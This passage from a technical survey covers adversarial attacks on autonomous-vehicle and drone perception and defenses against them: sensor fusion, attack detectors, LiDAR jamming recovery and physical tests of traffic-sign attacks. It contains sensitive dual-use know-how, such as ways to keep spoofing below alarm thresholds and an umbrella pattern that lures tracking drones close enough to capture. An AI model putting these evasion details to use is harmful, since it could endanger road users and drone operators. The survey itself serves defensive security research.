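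Late fusion has a drawback even without an attacker, and this design missed somewhat more real objects in normal driving. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian stands at a certain place, and that the camera and the LiDAR each record faint evidence that is 30 times more likely if a pedestrian is there than if not. Either sensor's evidence alone raises the probability to 23%, so in late fusion a detector with a 50% threshold discards it before the sensors' results are combined. Early fusion can use both pieces of evidence, which together raise the probability to 90% if the sensors' errors are independent.

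Sensor dropout trains a network to cope when data are missing. If training removes each sensor in a fraction $q$ of the examples, the network minimises

$$(1-2q)\,\ell(x_C, x_L) + q\,\ell(x_C, \varnothing) + q\,\ell(\varnothing, x_L),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training error, $x_C$ and $x_L$ are the camera and LiDAR data, and $\varnothing$ stands for no data. This prepares a car for a dead camera, but not necessarily for a deceived one. A network can learn to recognise a blank input and change its behaviour only then, while weighting the sensors as before whenever both send data.

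Training on faulty sensor data is closer to the conditions of an attack than training on missing data. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) trained a fused detector to withstand noise in one sensor at a time, and report that it kept its accuracy on clean data. As Cheng and colleagues point out, that noise was mainly random, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle an optimised patch.

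With reliability weighting, software estimates how trustworthy each sensor currently is and adjusts that sensor's influence to match. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for camera-radar systems but have not built or tested it. They propose separate weights for different parts of the scene, so that a local disturbance does not lower the weight of a camera's entire image. They acknowledge that the method's main weakness is that an attacked sensor can produce wrong data with high confidence. The Kalman filter already weights its inputs by their estimated reliability, and *Drift with Devil* shows how an attacker can exploit this.

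A cap on each sensor's weight limits the damage from an attack but makes the combined estimate less accurate when there is no attack. In the distance example at the start of this section, capping the LiDAR's weight at 80% would reduce the effect of a false 5-metre shift in its data from 4.99 metres to 4, but would raise the typical error without an attack from 10 centimetres to 41. The cap is therefore a poor choice when one sensor is so much more accurate than the other, and makes more sense when the two are of similar quality.

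Certified methods provide a mathematical guarantee. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes one for systems with several kinds of input. The software repeatedly draws a small random sample of pixels and a separate sample from the other sensor, makes a prediction from each pair of samples, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who alters a few pixels cannot affect the many samples that do not include them.

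A simple form of the argument shows both the guarantee and its price. Let sensor $i$ supply $n_i$ pixels or points, of which the attacker alters $r_i$ and each sample contains $k_i$. The share of samples that include at least one altered element is

$$\Delta = 1 - \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

If the winning answer leads the next by more than $2\Delta$ of the votes, the attack cannot change it. Suppose an image has 480,000 pixels, a patch covers 900 of them, and each sample contains 100 pixels from the image. Then $\Delta$ is 17%, and the winner needs a lead of 34 percentage points. If the attacker also alters 200 of 100,000 LiDAR points and each sample also contains 100 LiDAR points, the required lead rises to 64 percentage points.

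The model thus has to recognise a scene from one pixel in 4,800, which reduces its accuracy. With samples of 1,000 pixels, the patch would affect 85% of the samples and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also fails as the car approaches, because at half the distance the patch covers four times as many pixels and affects more than half of the 100-pixel samples. High-frequency removal is worse still, since over a 20-degree sector it alters about 5,600 of the 100,000 points, and nearly every sample contains an altered one.

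Wang and colleagues tested their method on finding the road surface in images and on recognising emotions, not on detecting objects in 3D. It gave stronger guarantees than an earlier method extended to two inputs. For a vehicle, such a guarantee currently covers small changes at long range better than it covers the attacks demonstrated in physical experiments.

A robotaxi has enough computing power to combine some of these options. It could use learned fusion to label objects and locate them exactly, and a separate, simpler process to slow the car for any solid object that the LiDAR or radar detects in its path. That process needs no label, so a patch on the object would not affect it. The designer would have to tune it so that the car doesn't brake for steam, spray and metal drain covers.

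On a small drone, the designer may have only the position filter to work with. One option is to limit how fast satellite data can move the estimate away from the inertial prediction. With a limit of 1 metre per second, a spoofer could still move the drone's estimated position by 60 metres in a minute. If the inertial estimate had drifted by 40 metres during a genuine loss of signal, correcting it under the same limit would take 40 seconds.

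## Detecting disagreement and choosing a safe response

Limiting a sensor's influence reduces the damage false data can do, but the vehicle still drives as if nothing were wrong. A run-time check looks for signs of an attack while the vehicle is moving, so that the vehicle can change how it drives. The designer has to decide how large a mismatch should raise an alarm and how the vehicle should respond. The response needs as much thought as the alarm, because some attackers want the vehicle to stop.

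### From a mismatch to an alarm

Suppose a LiDAR and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead, with typical errors of 0.1 and 0.4 metres. The software uses the LiDAR to predict what the radar should report. If the LiDAR distance is 30 metres, the radar distance should also be about 30 metres. The software then divides the mismatch by its normal size:

$$r_t = \frac{|d_R - d_L|}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_L^2}}$$

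The denominator is 0.41 metres, so an attacker who shifts the radar distance by 1 metre produces a mismatch of about 2.4. Ordinary errors produce a mismatch at least that large in 1.5% of checks. At ten checks a second, an alarm set at that level would go off about every seven seconds even with no attack.

The software can avoid this by adding up mismatches over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - a), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h.$$

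The allowance $a$ absorbs ordinary errors, and $h$ is the alarm threshold. With $a = 1.5$ and $h = 5$, the 1-metre shift adds about 0.9 to the total at each check and raises the alarm after about 0.6 seconds. If the attacker keeps the shift well below 0.6 metres, the average mismatch is smaller than the allowance and the total keeps falling back to zero. Lowering $a$ or $h$ would catch smaller shifts but cause more false alarms.

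When two sensors disagree, the alarm does not show which one is wrong. To decide, the software needs a third sensor or a reason to trust one of the two over the other.

### Other sensors, earlier frames, maps and physics

A check between sensors can compare several sensors of the same type. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments. If an attack makes the sensors agree, for example by using a shape that hides an object from both camera and LiDAR, a check between them finds no mismatch.

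A temporal consistency check predicts each object's current position from its earlier motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this to LiDAR and looks for detected objects that do not match the predictions. A phantom car that suddenly appears in the middle of the road has no earlier positions from which it could have been predicted. But an attacker who keeps spoofing the phantom soon gives it earlier positions, and the paper leaves attacks on consecutive frames to later work.

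A map shows where fixed objects should be. If it contains a stop sign that the camera does not detect, the car can slow down anyway. The map does not show pedestrians, and it may be wrong after roadworks. Comparing it with the camera's detections also depends on the car's position, so a spoofed position can make every sign appear to be missing.

Physics offers a different kind of prediction. A solid object blocks laser beams, so the road behind it returns no points. For a LiDAR at height $H$ and an object of height $k$ at distance $d$, this shadow ends at

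$$\frac{dH}{H-k}.$$

A car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away, seen from a height of 2 metres, should hide the road behind it up to 40 metres away. A phantom car drawn with only 60 points leaves road points visible in that area, so Sun and colleagues' check can expose it. The check is less useful against a phantom drawn with thousands of points, because a LiDAR that reports one distance per pulse then loses the road points too. The check can also reveal a hidden object if its shadow remains after its own points have gone, but Capraru and colleagues found that a wet road produces similar gaps.

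### Why sensors disagree without an attack

Sensors that work correctly often disagree. A LiDAR may detect a pedestrian who is too far away for the camera's detector. Radar can sometimes detect a car hidden behind another, because radio waves pass underneath the nearer one. Fog affects cameras and LiDAR much more than radar. A calibration error of half a degree between two sensors shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 44 centimetres. This shift occurs in every frame, so accumulating mismatches over time makes the problem worse.

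The software therefore has to predict when a sensor is likely to miss an object. Suppose a camera normally detects pedestrians in 98% of frames at 20 metres and in 40% at 80 metres. The software should then give a miss at 20 metres a lot of weight and a miss at 80 metres very little. An attacker can exploit this by acting at long range, in fog or behind a parked van, where the check tolerates the most disagreement.

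### What a false alarm rate means on the road

A low false-alarm rate per check can still be too high for a vehicle, because the software checks so often. At 10 checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the vehicle has 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about three in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would have nearly 2,900 in a shift.

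Requiring several consecutive mismatches before raising the alarm can greatly reduce this number, but only if the false mismatches are independent. The table compares independent false mismatches with ones that begin at the same rate but each have a 90% chance of continuing into the next check, as might happen with spray or poor calibration.

| Consecutive mismatches required | Extra distance travelled at 60 km/h | False alarms per 8-hour shift, independent | False alarms per 8-hour shift, persistent |
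|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 m | 0.00003 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6.7 m | Practically none | 1.9 |
| 10 | 15 m | Practically none | 1.1 |

When mismatches persist, waiting for ten takes 15 metres and removes only about 60% of the false alarms. A designer therefore has to measure both how often false mismatches begin on real drives and how long they last.

If false mismatches are close to independent, requiring several in a row reduces false alarms enough that the designer can make each check more sensitive. A check with a false mismatch rate of 1% would raise 360 false alarms an hour if every mismatch triggered one. Requiring three in a row reduces that to 0.036 an hour, but the vehicle travels 3.3 metres further before the alarm. However, an attack that causes a mismatch in 90% of checks has only a 59% chance of producing five in a row in the first five checks.

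A majority vote tolerates such gaps. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) combines a single-image attack detector with a majority vote over the frames of traffic-sign videos. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a vote over five frames is right 94% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a pattern that evades the detector in one frame will often evade it in the next.

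*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) suggests waiting much longer and treating a disturbance as an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost object. Jia and colleagues set the tracker to keep lost objects for 60 frames, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 metres. The rule suits attacks that erase an object but would miss their attack on the tracker, which needs only three altered frames.

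### Checking whether a person moves like a car

The best-known check of this kind compares an object's label with its movement. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a neural network to guess an object's class from the size and position of its bounding box over several frames, without using the image. Their system, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the guess differs from the camera detector's label. For example, a van mislabelled as a person should trigger the alarm because its box is still wide and moves at traffic speed.

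PercepGuard detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks on recorded drives. When the attacker also optimised the patch to evade PercepGuard, detection fell to 85.6%. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised detection to 99% in simulated data, because changing the shape of a bounding box does not automatically change those speeds. When the attacker could falsify data from three sensors at once, detection fell to 73%.

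The size of the area the attacker controls also affects detection. In one simulation, a projector could alter anything in the scene except the sky, and PercepGuard detected 42% of the attacks without speed data. It detected 97% in a separate simulated dataset that included speed data.

Man and colleagues also drove behind a vehicle carrying a large screen and used a projector in other runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. The researchers could not test the screen or projector outdoors in daylight, because sunlight overwhelmed both.

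The main practical problem is false alarms, which reached 5% of normal sequences. On a street with 20 tracked objects, the software would wrongly flag one on average. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the car more cautious about that object, but far too high if it makes the car stop.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 attack sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians, and reported an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. F1 reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Detecting 99% of attacks, with false alarms on 5% of normal sequences, would give 0.97 if the test had equal numbers of normal and attacked sequences, but 0.78 if it had about 11 normal sequences for every attacked one. The lower score therefore does not by itself show that PercepGuard detected fewer attacks.

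In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker shifts a vehicle's bounding box slightly so that the software predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label, but here the label stays correct and the movement still looks like a vehicle's. It flagged 4 of 400 attack scenes, or 1%. It can flag 5% of normal sequences by mistake, so its alarms are useless against this attack. The paper instead proposes checking whether the apparent motion is possible for a real vehicle.

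Some checks make adaptive attacks much harder. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that evading their check required perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

### Watching the car's own motion

PercepGuard examines detected objects, so it cannot find one that an attacker has hidden. *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by monitoring the car's own motion. The paper reports that a physical pattern usually works in some frames and fails in others as the car approaches, which can make the car brake, speed up and brake again.

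VisionGuard predicts the car's position and speed from its recent motion and compares the predictions with GPS and inertial sensor data. A large mismatch starts a warning period rather than an immediate alarm, because pulling away from a standstill or braking for a red light can also cause a large mismatch. The software adds up the mismatches over the next 50 steps. If the total passes a threshold, it raises an alarm, ignores further driving commands and gradually slows the car to a stop. Otherwise it cancels the warning.

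VisionGuard detected every attack in 45 recorded runs with two attacks on a stop sign. Detection took an average of 5.0 seconds for one attack and 6.5 seconds for the other. A car at 60 km/h travels 84 and 109 metres in those times. Some of that time may pass before the attack has any effect, but VisionGuard can detect an attack only after the car starts driving strangely.

A steady attack could avoid detection. If a stop sign stays hidden for the whole approach, the car drives past at constant speed, which matches the prediction from its earlier motion. Han and colleagues argue that existing physical patterns cannot work that consistently, but they limit their claim to stationary objects. Sato and colleagues' laser kept cars hidden for more than 10 seconds, so the argument does not extend to LiDAR removal.

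### Checking a LiDAR position against inertial sensors

Many vehicles use LiDAR to work out their position through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software aligns each scan with earlier ones to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. Engineers had thought LiDAR SLAM was hard to attack in cities and indoors, where walls and corners provide many points to align.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack on LiDAR-based SLAM that injects a false wall into the LiDAR data and moves it steadily towards or away from the vehicle. SLAM software matches points between scans and rejects pairs that are too far apart to be the same surface. If the false wall moves less than this distance limit between scans, the software accepts it and calculates a vehicle movement that did not happen.

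The most effective speed for the attacker to move the wall thus depends on the threshold meant to exclude bad data. With a limit of 1 metre, the position error was largest when the wall moved just under 1 metre per scan, and with a limit of half a metre, that speed was halved. A tighter limit constrains the attacker but may also reject correct matches when the vehicle moves quickly.

Nagata and colleagues simulated a spoofer at 100 places along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. On average across three SLAM programs, a stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases and the moving one in 87.2%. In an indoor physical trial, the moving wall succeeded in nearly all of 100 runs, but these runs reprocessed the recorded data with different random settings and were not separate physical attacks. The LiDAR was again the VLP-16.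 Nagata and colleagues expect randomised timing or pulse fingerprinting to limit the attack.

Their defense, ISD-SLAM, compares the SLAM result with dead reckoning, which means estimating movement from inertial sensors and wheel rotation alone. Laser light does not affect these sensors. The software calculates a direction error and a speed error and combines them:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}.$$

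When $D$ passes a threshold, the software discards the SLAM position and continues with dead reckoning. After the attack it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one. Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and threshold on one simulated route and tested them on others. They report that 96% of alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96) and that the software detected 97% of attacks (a recall of 0.97). They did not test the defense in the physical trial.

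Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of all checks took place during an attack, these figures would imply false alarms in 4% of normal checks, or more than 1,400 an hour at ten checks a second. If only a tenth did, they would still imply about 160 an hour. In these results, the mismatch separates attacked from normal data well, but a designer would need to test the threshold on long drives without attacks to find out whether it is usable.

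Dead reckoning can also keep a car in its lane only briefly. Nagata and colleagues cite position errors of 0.29 metres on ordinary roads and 0.74 metres on motorways as enough to leave a lane. If the estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, a car at 60 km/h drifts 0.29 metres sideways in two seconds. The car therefore needs another way to find the lane, such as a camera, or it has to slow down at once.

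Slowing down also causes an error when ISD-SLAM joins the two paths, because it assumes that the vehicle moved at constant velocity between them. If a car braked at 3 metres per second squared for five seconds, that assumption would place it 37 metres too far along the road. The designer should use measured inertial and wheel data for this step instead.

Nagata and colleagues also did not adapt the attack in their tests to the defense. They say that ISD-SLAM suppresses abrupt errors, but it is unclear how well it handles slow ones. A false drift of 10 centimetres per second might stay below a speed threshold, yet it would move the estimate by about 0.3 metres in three seconds. The team also found it hard to choose the weights for a route they did not know in advance.

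### Recovering a jammed LiDAR scan

Detecting high-frequency removal shows that part of the scan is unreliable, but it does not restore a pedestrian the attack has hidden. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover some of the missing objects.

For each measurement, a LiDAR records the full waveform, which is the strength of the incoming light over time. The sensor normally converts one peak to a distance and discards the rest. Under attack, that peak usually comes from the attacker's laser, but the weaker echo from the real object is still in the waveform.

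Modern LiDARs also take several measurements at the same moment. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so the same pulses appear in every waveform. The real echoes differ because each of the LiDAR's own beams hits a different surface. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveforms as background, real echo or attack. The software then removes the attack pulses and picks the strongest remaining peak.

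Under attack and without a defense, about 3% of points in simulated nuScenes scenes were within half a metre of their true position. PULSAR-Net raised this to 86% with five simultaneous measurements. With only one measurement at a time, it recovered 68% of the points, but a standard detector then scored only 0.9 out of 100 at finding objects, compared with 63 with five measurements and 70 without an attack. Recovering most of the points therefore does not prove that the car can detect objects again.

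The physical tests used a LiDAR, built with a major supplier, that outputs full waveforms. PULSAR-Net, trained only on simulated attacks, recovered 92% of the vehicles that a real laser had erased when the LiDAR was stationary, and 73% on drives at up to 30.5 km/h. These results are for vehicles, which return far more points than pedestrians.

The effect of a 73% detection rate depends on whether the tracker is already tracking the object. Occasional misses will not remove an existing track, but starting a new track that requires six consecutive detections would take about 21 scans on average if detections were independent from scan to scan, compared with six if every detection succeeded. At ten scans a second and 60 km/h, the car would travel about 35 metres instead of 10 before the track started.

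Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the network may create false objects, but they did not analyse these in the driving tests. They recommend running the network only after a separate detector has found an attack, and say the car should still slow down or move to a safe place. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot send different pulses to each receiver, which seems reasonable if the attacker is at a distance. Light strong enough to saturate the receivers might be a bigger problem, because it could leave no echo to recover.

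### Slowing down, dropping a sensor or handing over

Slowing down is often the best first response because it helps no matter which sensor is wrong, and a false alarm does little harm. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 28 metres to react and stop from 60 km/h needs about 9 metres from 30 km/h. Sudden braking is dangerous on a motorway, so the car should slow gradually there.

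A designer can set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping, because three unnecessary slowdowns in a shift might be tolerable but three unnecessary stops in fast traffic would not be.

Dropping the suspect sensor is risky because an attacker could use an obvious attack on the best sensor to make the car rely on weaker ones. In the earlier invented example with the any-one rule, hiding a pedestrian took 26 units of effort, 20 of them to deceive the LiDAR. If the attacker can instead make the LiDAR look faulty with 3 units of effort, and the software responds by ignoring it, hiding the pedestrian takes only 9 units.

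A safer rule is to stop using the suspect sensor's readings as evidence that the road is clear, but still let the car slow down in response to them.

Handing control to a person takes time and depends on that person's attention. A car at 60 km/h travels 83 metres in five seconds. A robotaxi has no driver, so help has to come from remote staff over a radio link, which an attacker may also be able to jam. The car therefore needs to be able to reach a safe state without their help.

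### When the attacker wants the car to stop

In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco to protest the expansion of the service. The cars switched on their hazard lights and stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. No sensor had received a false signal, so a check for sensor disagreement would not have helped.

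California approved round-the-clock paid rides for both companies the following month. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a crash. A human-driven car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a normal way to reach a safe state, but the software had misjudged the collision.

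General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept expanding. The recent attacks in Denver suggest that cones still stop robotaxis, and Waymo's growth has given attackers more cars to target.

The designer can still reduce what an attacker gains from a stop. If the only problem is a disagreement between sensors, the car could continue slowly to a busier, well-lit place before stopping, which would matter if someone were trying to rob the passenger. If people are blocking the car, remote staff can talk to the passenger and call the police. The staff also need a quick way to restart the car safely, because an attack that delays it for two minutes achieves much less than one that blocks a street for an hour.

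### A drone with no safe stop

A drone may have only seconds to choose a response. If it rejects a suspect satellite position, it can continue on inertial data, but a constant acceleration error of $b$ causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$. With $b = 0.05$ metres per second squared, the position error is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A small drone that uses the same fallback as ISD-SLAM has no wheel sensors to slow this growth, and hovering does not help if the drone cannot measure whether it is moving.

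*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits a different missing measurement. Many consumer drones follow a person by keeping the box that the tracker draws around them the same size in the camera image. The researchers printed an umbrella with a pattern that makes the tracker shrink this box. The drone's software responds as if the person were walking away, so the drone flies closer until someone can catch it or it crashes.

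The attack succeeded every time in physical tests on a drone that the researchers built and whose tracking model they knew. They also captured or crashed commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir without knowing those drones' tracking models. They designed the attack to keep the box's position and movement consistent, and report that it can bypass current consistency checks.

Checking whether the motion is physically plausible might not expose the attack. If the umbrella draws a drone from 10 metres to 2 metres in eight seconds, the person appears to be moving away at 1 metre per second, a normal walking pace. A rule to stay at least 5 metres away would not help either if the drone estimates distance from the same false box. A rangefinder or a second camera could provide an independent distance, but would add weight and shorten flight time, as described earlier.

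If the drone detects the mismatch, it can back away and climb, using its motion sensors for the first few metres. That protects it from capture but also ends the tracking, which may be all the person with the umbrella wanted. The operator has to decide before the flight whether to lose sight of the target or risk the drone.

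## Testing from datasets to moving vehicles

Developers usually test a perception system on recorded data before road tests, because recordings are cheap and anyone can repeat the test. More realistic tests cost more and give the tester less control over the conditions. An attack's success rate can also rise or fall at each step. A printed pattern that fools a research model may have no effect on a production car. Even a pattern that works only part of the time may be enough to lead a car to the wrong destination.

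| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dataset | Which errors follow from a known change to the data, across thousands of scenes | Whether anyone could make that change physically, and whether the vehicle would drive differently |
| Simulation | Whether errors add up to a crash or a wrong turn | Whether real sensors, surfaces and light behave as modelled |
| Printed or projected attack on a bench | Whether the attack survives printing, lighting and a real sensor | The effects of speed, changing distance and tracking |
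| Moving vehicle | Whether the attacker can keep the attack working for long enough | How a product with different software would respond |
| Complete commercial product | Whether anything between the sensor and the driver stops the attack | Why the attack failed, and whether a better one would work |
| Independent team free to adapt | Whether someone who keeps trying finds a way in | Attacks beyond the team's time, skill and budget |

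These tests measure different things, so a success rate from one cannot replace a result from another. For example, Sato and colleagues used a roadside laser to hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR on a vehicle passing at 60 km/h. A person was driving, so the experiment did not test whether the software would have braked.

### Scores for fog, blur and lost data

Many robustness scores for 3D perception come from corruption benchmarks. To make one, researchers take a public driving dataset and degrade its images and LiDAR scans with simulated weather and faults. Dong and colleagues built a widely used set in 2023. According to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), they designed 27 corruptions and applied them to three datasets to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions include snow, fog, strong sunlight, missing LiDAR points, motion blur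 and misalignment between camera and LiDAR. Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

Other benchmarks cover different sensors and faults. *Robo3D* (2023) corrupts LiDAR data in eight ways, each at light, moderate and heavy strength, and tests both models that detect objects and models that label every point. RoboBEV tests systems that use several cameras. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) degrades the camera and LiDAR data in nuScenes, applying each corruption at several strengths. It saves the altered data so other researchers can run their own detectors on it.

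A buyer who sees one of these scores should check what it covers and whether the developer trained the model on the same corruptions. The KITTI-C score in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* covers only cars, at moderate difficulty, so it doesn't measure pedestrian detection. The nuScenes-C score covers ten classes of object. A model trained on the benchmark's fog may do well in that fog without doing any better in other fog. Dong and colleagues added noise only to the validation data and left the training data clean, as *RoboFusion* (2024) points out.

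Even a high score doesn't show how a detector would perform under a deliberate attack. Suppose a detector scores 70 under 26 of the corruptions and 5 under the other one. Its average is still 67.6, but an attacker would pick the corruption that lowers the score to 5. An attacker also isn't limited to these 27 corruptions, and can aim at one object. One of Robo3D's corruptions simulates crosstalk, in which a LiDAR picks up another LiDAR's pulses and records false points. This resembles spoofing, but the benchmark scatters the false points at random, whereas a spoofer would try to place them where a pedestrian is standing.

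A poor score is more useful to a security tester than a good one. If a detector already loses pedestrians when a few random points are missing, an attacker who can choose the points should need to remove even fewer.

### From a pasted pattern to a printed one

A common way to test a chosen pattern in simulated images is to render the scene with a plain green panel on the object, then paste the pattern over the green with image-editing software. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this method. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the panel can make the pattern's appearance change between frames in a way that a printed pattern's would not. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond correctly to the light in the scene. According to the paper, the inconsistency between frames leads testers to overestimate attacks and underestimate defenses.

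The evaluation system ALLUDE puts an adversarial pattern on the object before rendering. A game engine draws the scene, and a second renderer calculates how each colour on the object affects the detector, which the engine cannot do. Users can vary the object, scene, weather, detector, attack method and camera path, for a total of 5,400 combinations.

Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of these. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack, which a simple success rate would have counted as successful attacks. In 40 of the remaining 86, the attack lowered the detection score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results depended most on the object. The attack worked on traffic lights in all 8 cases, but on pedestrians in only 1 of 10 and on fire hydrants in none of 10. These results don't rank the objects cleanly, because the system could alter only the clothing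 on pedestrians, and the same texture setting changes some objects more than others.

Camera movement also reduced the attacks' success rate, from 78% with a fixed, raised camera to 20% with a camera that flew over the object. Phute and colleagues then tested finished car textures without adjusting them for each view. The table gives the detection scores at noon in clear weather for an unaltered car, a random texture, ALLUDE's optimised texture and RAUCA, a camouflage pattern published by other researchers. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

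| Camera | Unaltered car | Random texture | ALLUDE texture | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed, in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Flying over | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Circling closely | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Circling widely | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The optimised texture hid the car from the raised view, but under a moving camera it did no better than random colours. ALLUDE's texture and RAUCA both reduced the score to zero in all nine weather and lighting conditions, but random colours alone brought it to 0.10 or lower in five of them, so optimisation added little in those five.

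A real pattern also has to be printed, and printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this limit for patterns on vehicle roofs that a drone's camera sees from almost directly overhead. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised two patterns with identical settings, one using an idealised set of colours and the other only colours their printer had produced.

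Whether the printable or the idealised pattern worked better depended on the target model, and three optimisation runs for each set of colours gave clear differences in both directions. Against one model that labels every pixel in an image, the printable pattern succeeded 78% of the time and the idealised one 66%. Against a model that finds objects from a text description, the printable pattern succeeded 43% of the time and the idealised one 55%. Shrestha and colleagues found that neither the number of inks nor their vividness explained this. A tester therefore has to optimise the pattern with the real printer's colours, because subtracting a fixed amount from a digital success rate doesn't correct for printing.

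Their use of a control is just as useful. For every attack, they also placed an ordinary design of the same size on the same roof and subtracted its success rate:

$$\text{net success} = \text{success of the pattern} - \text{success of an ordinary decal}.$$

Against the detector RetinaNet, the idealised pattern succeeded 5.3% of the time and the ordinary decal 3.4%, a net effect of only 1.9 percentage points. The net effect did not exceed 2.6 points for any of the four object detectors. These results come from a simulated city with three test vehicles, so they are better evidence of how the patterns compare than of how often they would succeed on real roads.

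Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, and none of the decals worked. They report that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% they found in simulation.

### Six sign patterns against four cars

A complete product contains software that outsiders cannot inspect, and some of it may stop an attack that fools a detector. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that altered speed-limit signs had fooled the production sign-recognition system of a real car in drive-by tests. They had no access to the system's model, so they designed signs on their own. They expected fewer than 5% of these signs to work on the car, and so developed a way to make and test many. Their result showed that such an attack was possible on one car, but not how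 common the weakness was.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is the broadest test of that question. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not say which, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both, which gave five functions to attack.

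Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors and that had already worked on models other than the ones used to design them. None of the original teams had released its code, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as the originals or better. They optimised each attack on two public detectors, which produced six patterns for each kind of sign. They tested the six patterns against five functions, driving past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations. They counted an attack as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

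| Attack | Success against other research models, as first published | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful patterns targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car, and they worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record did worst on the cars, even though its designers had reported success against one unnamed commercial vehicle. Success rates against research models are therefore a poor guide to which attack will work on a product.

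The low average can make the cars seem safer than they are, because an attacker would not use all six patterns equally. Someone who rented the vulnerable car could try each pattern, then use only the two that worked. With those two patterns, one of the five functions (20%) failed, and it failed every time.

Three runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues say they could not calculate statistical significance for each combination because the results did not vary, but an exact binomial calculation doesn't need variation. They limited the runs because three of each test already took more than two hours per car. They estimate that 30 of each would have taken at least ten hours, and that the light would have changed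 too much for a fair comparison.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software. The study also measured only what the car displayed to its driver, not how a self-driving car would behave at a stop sign.

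### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

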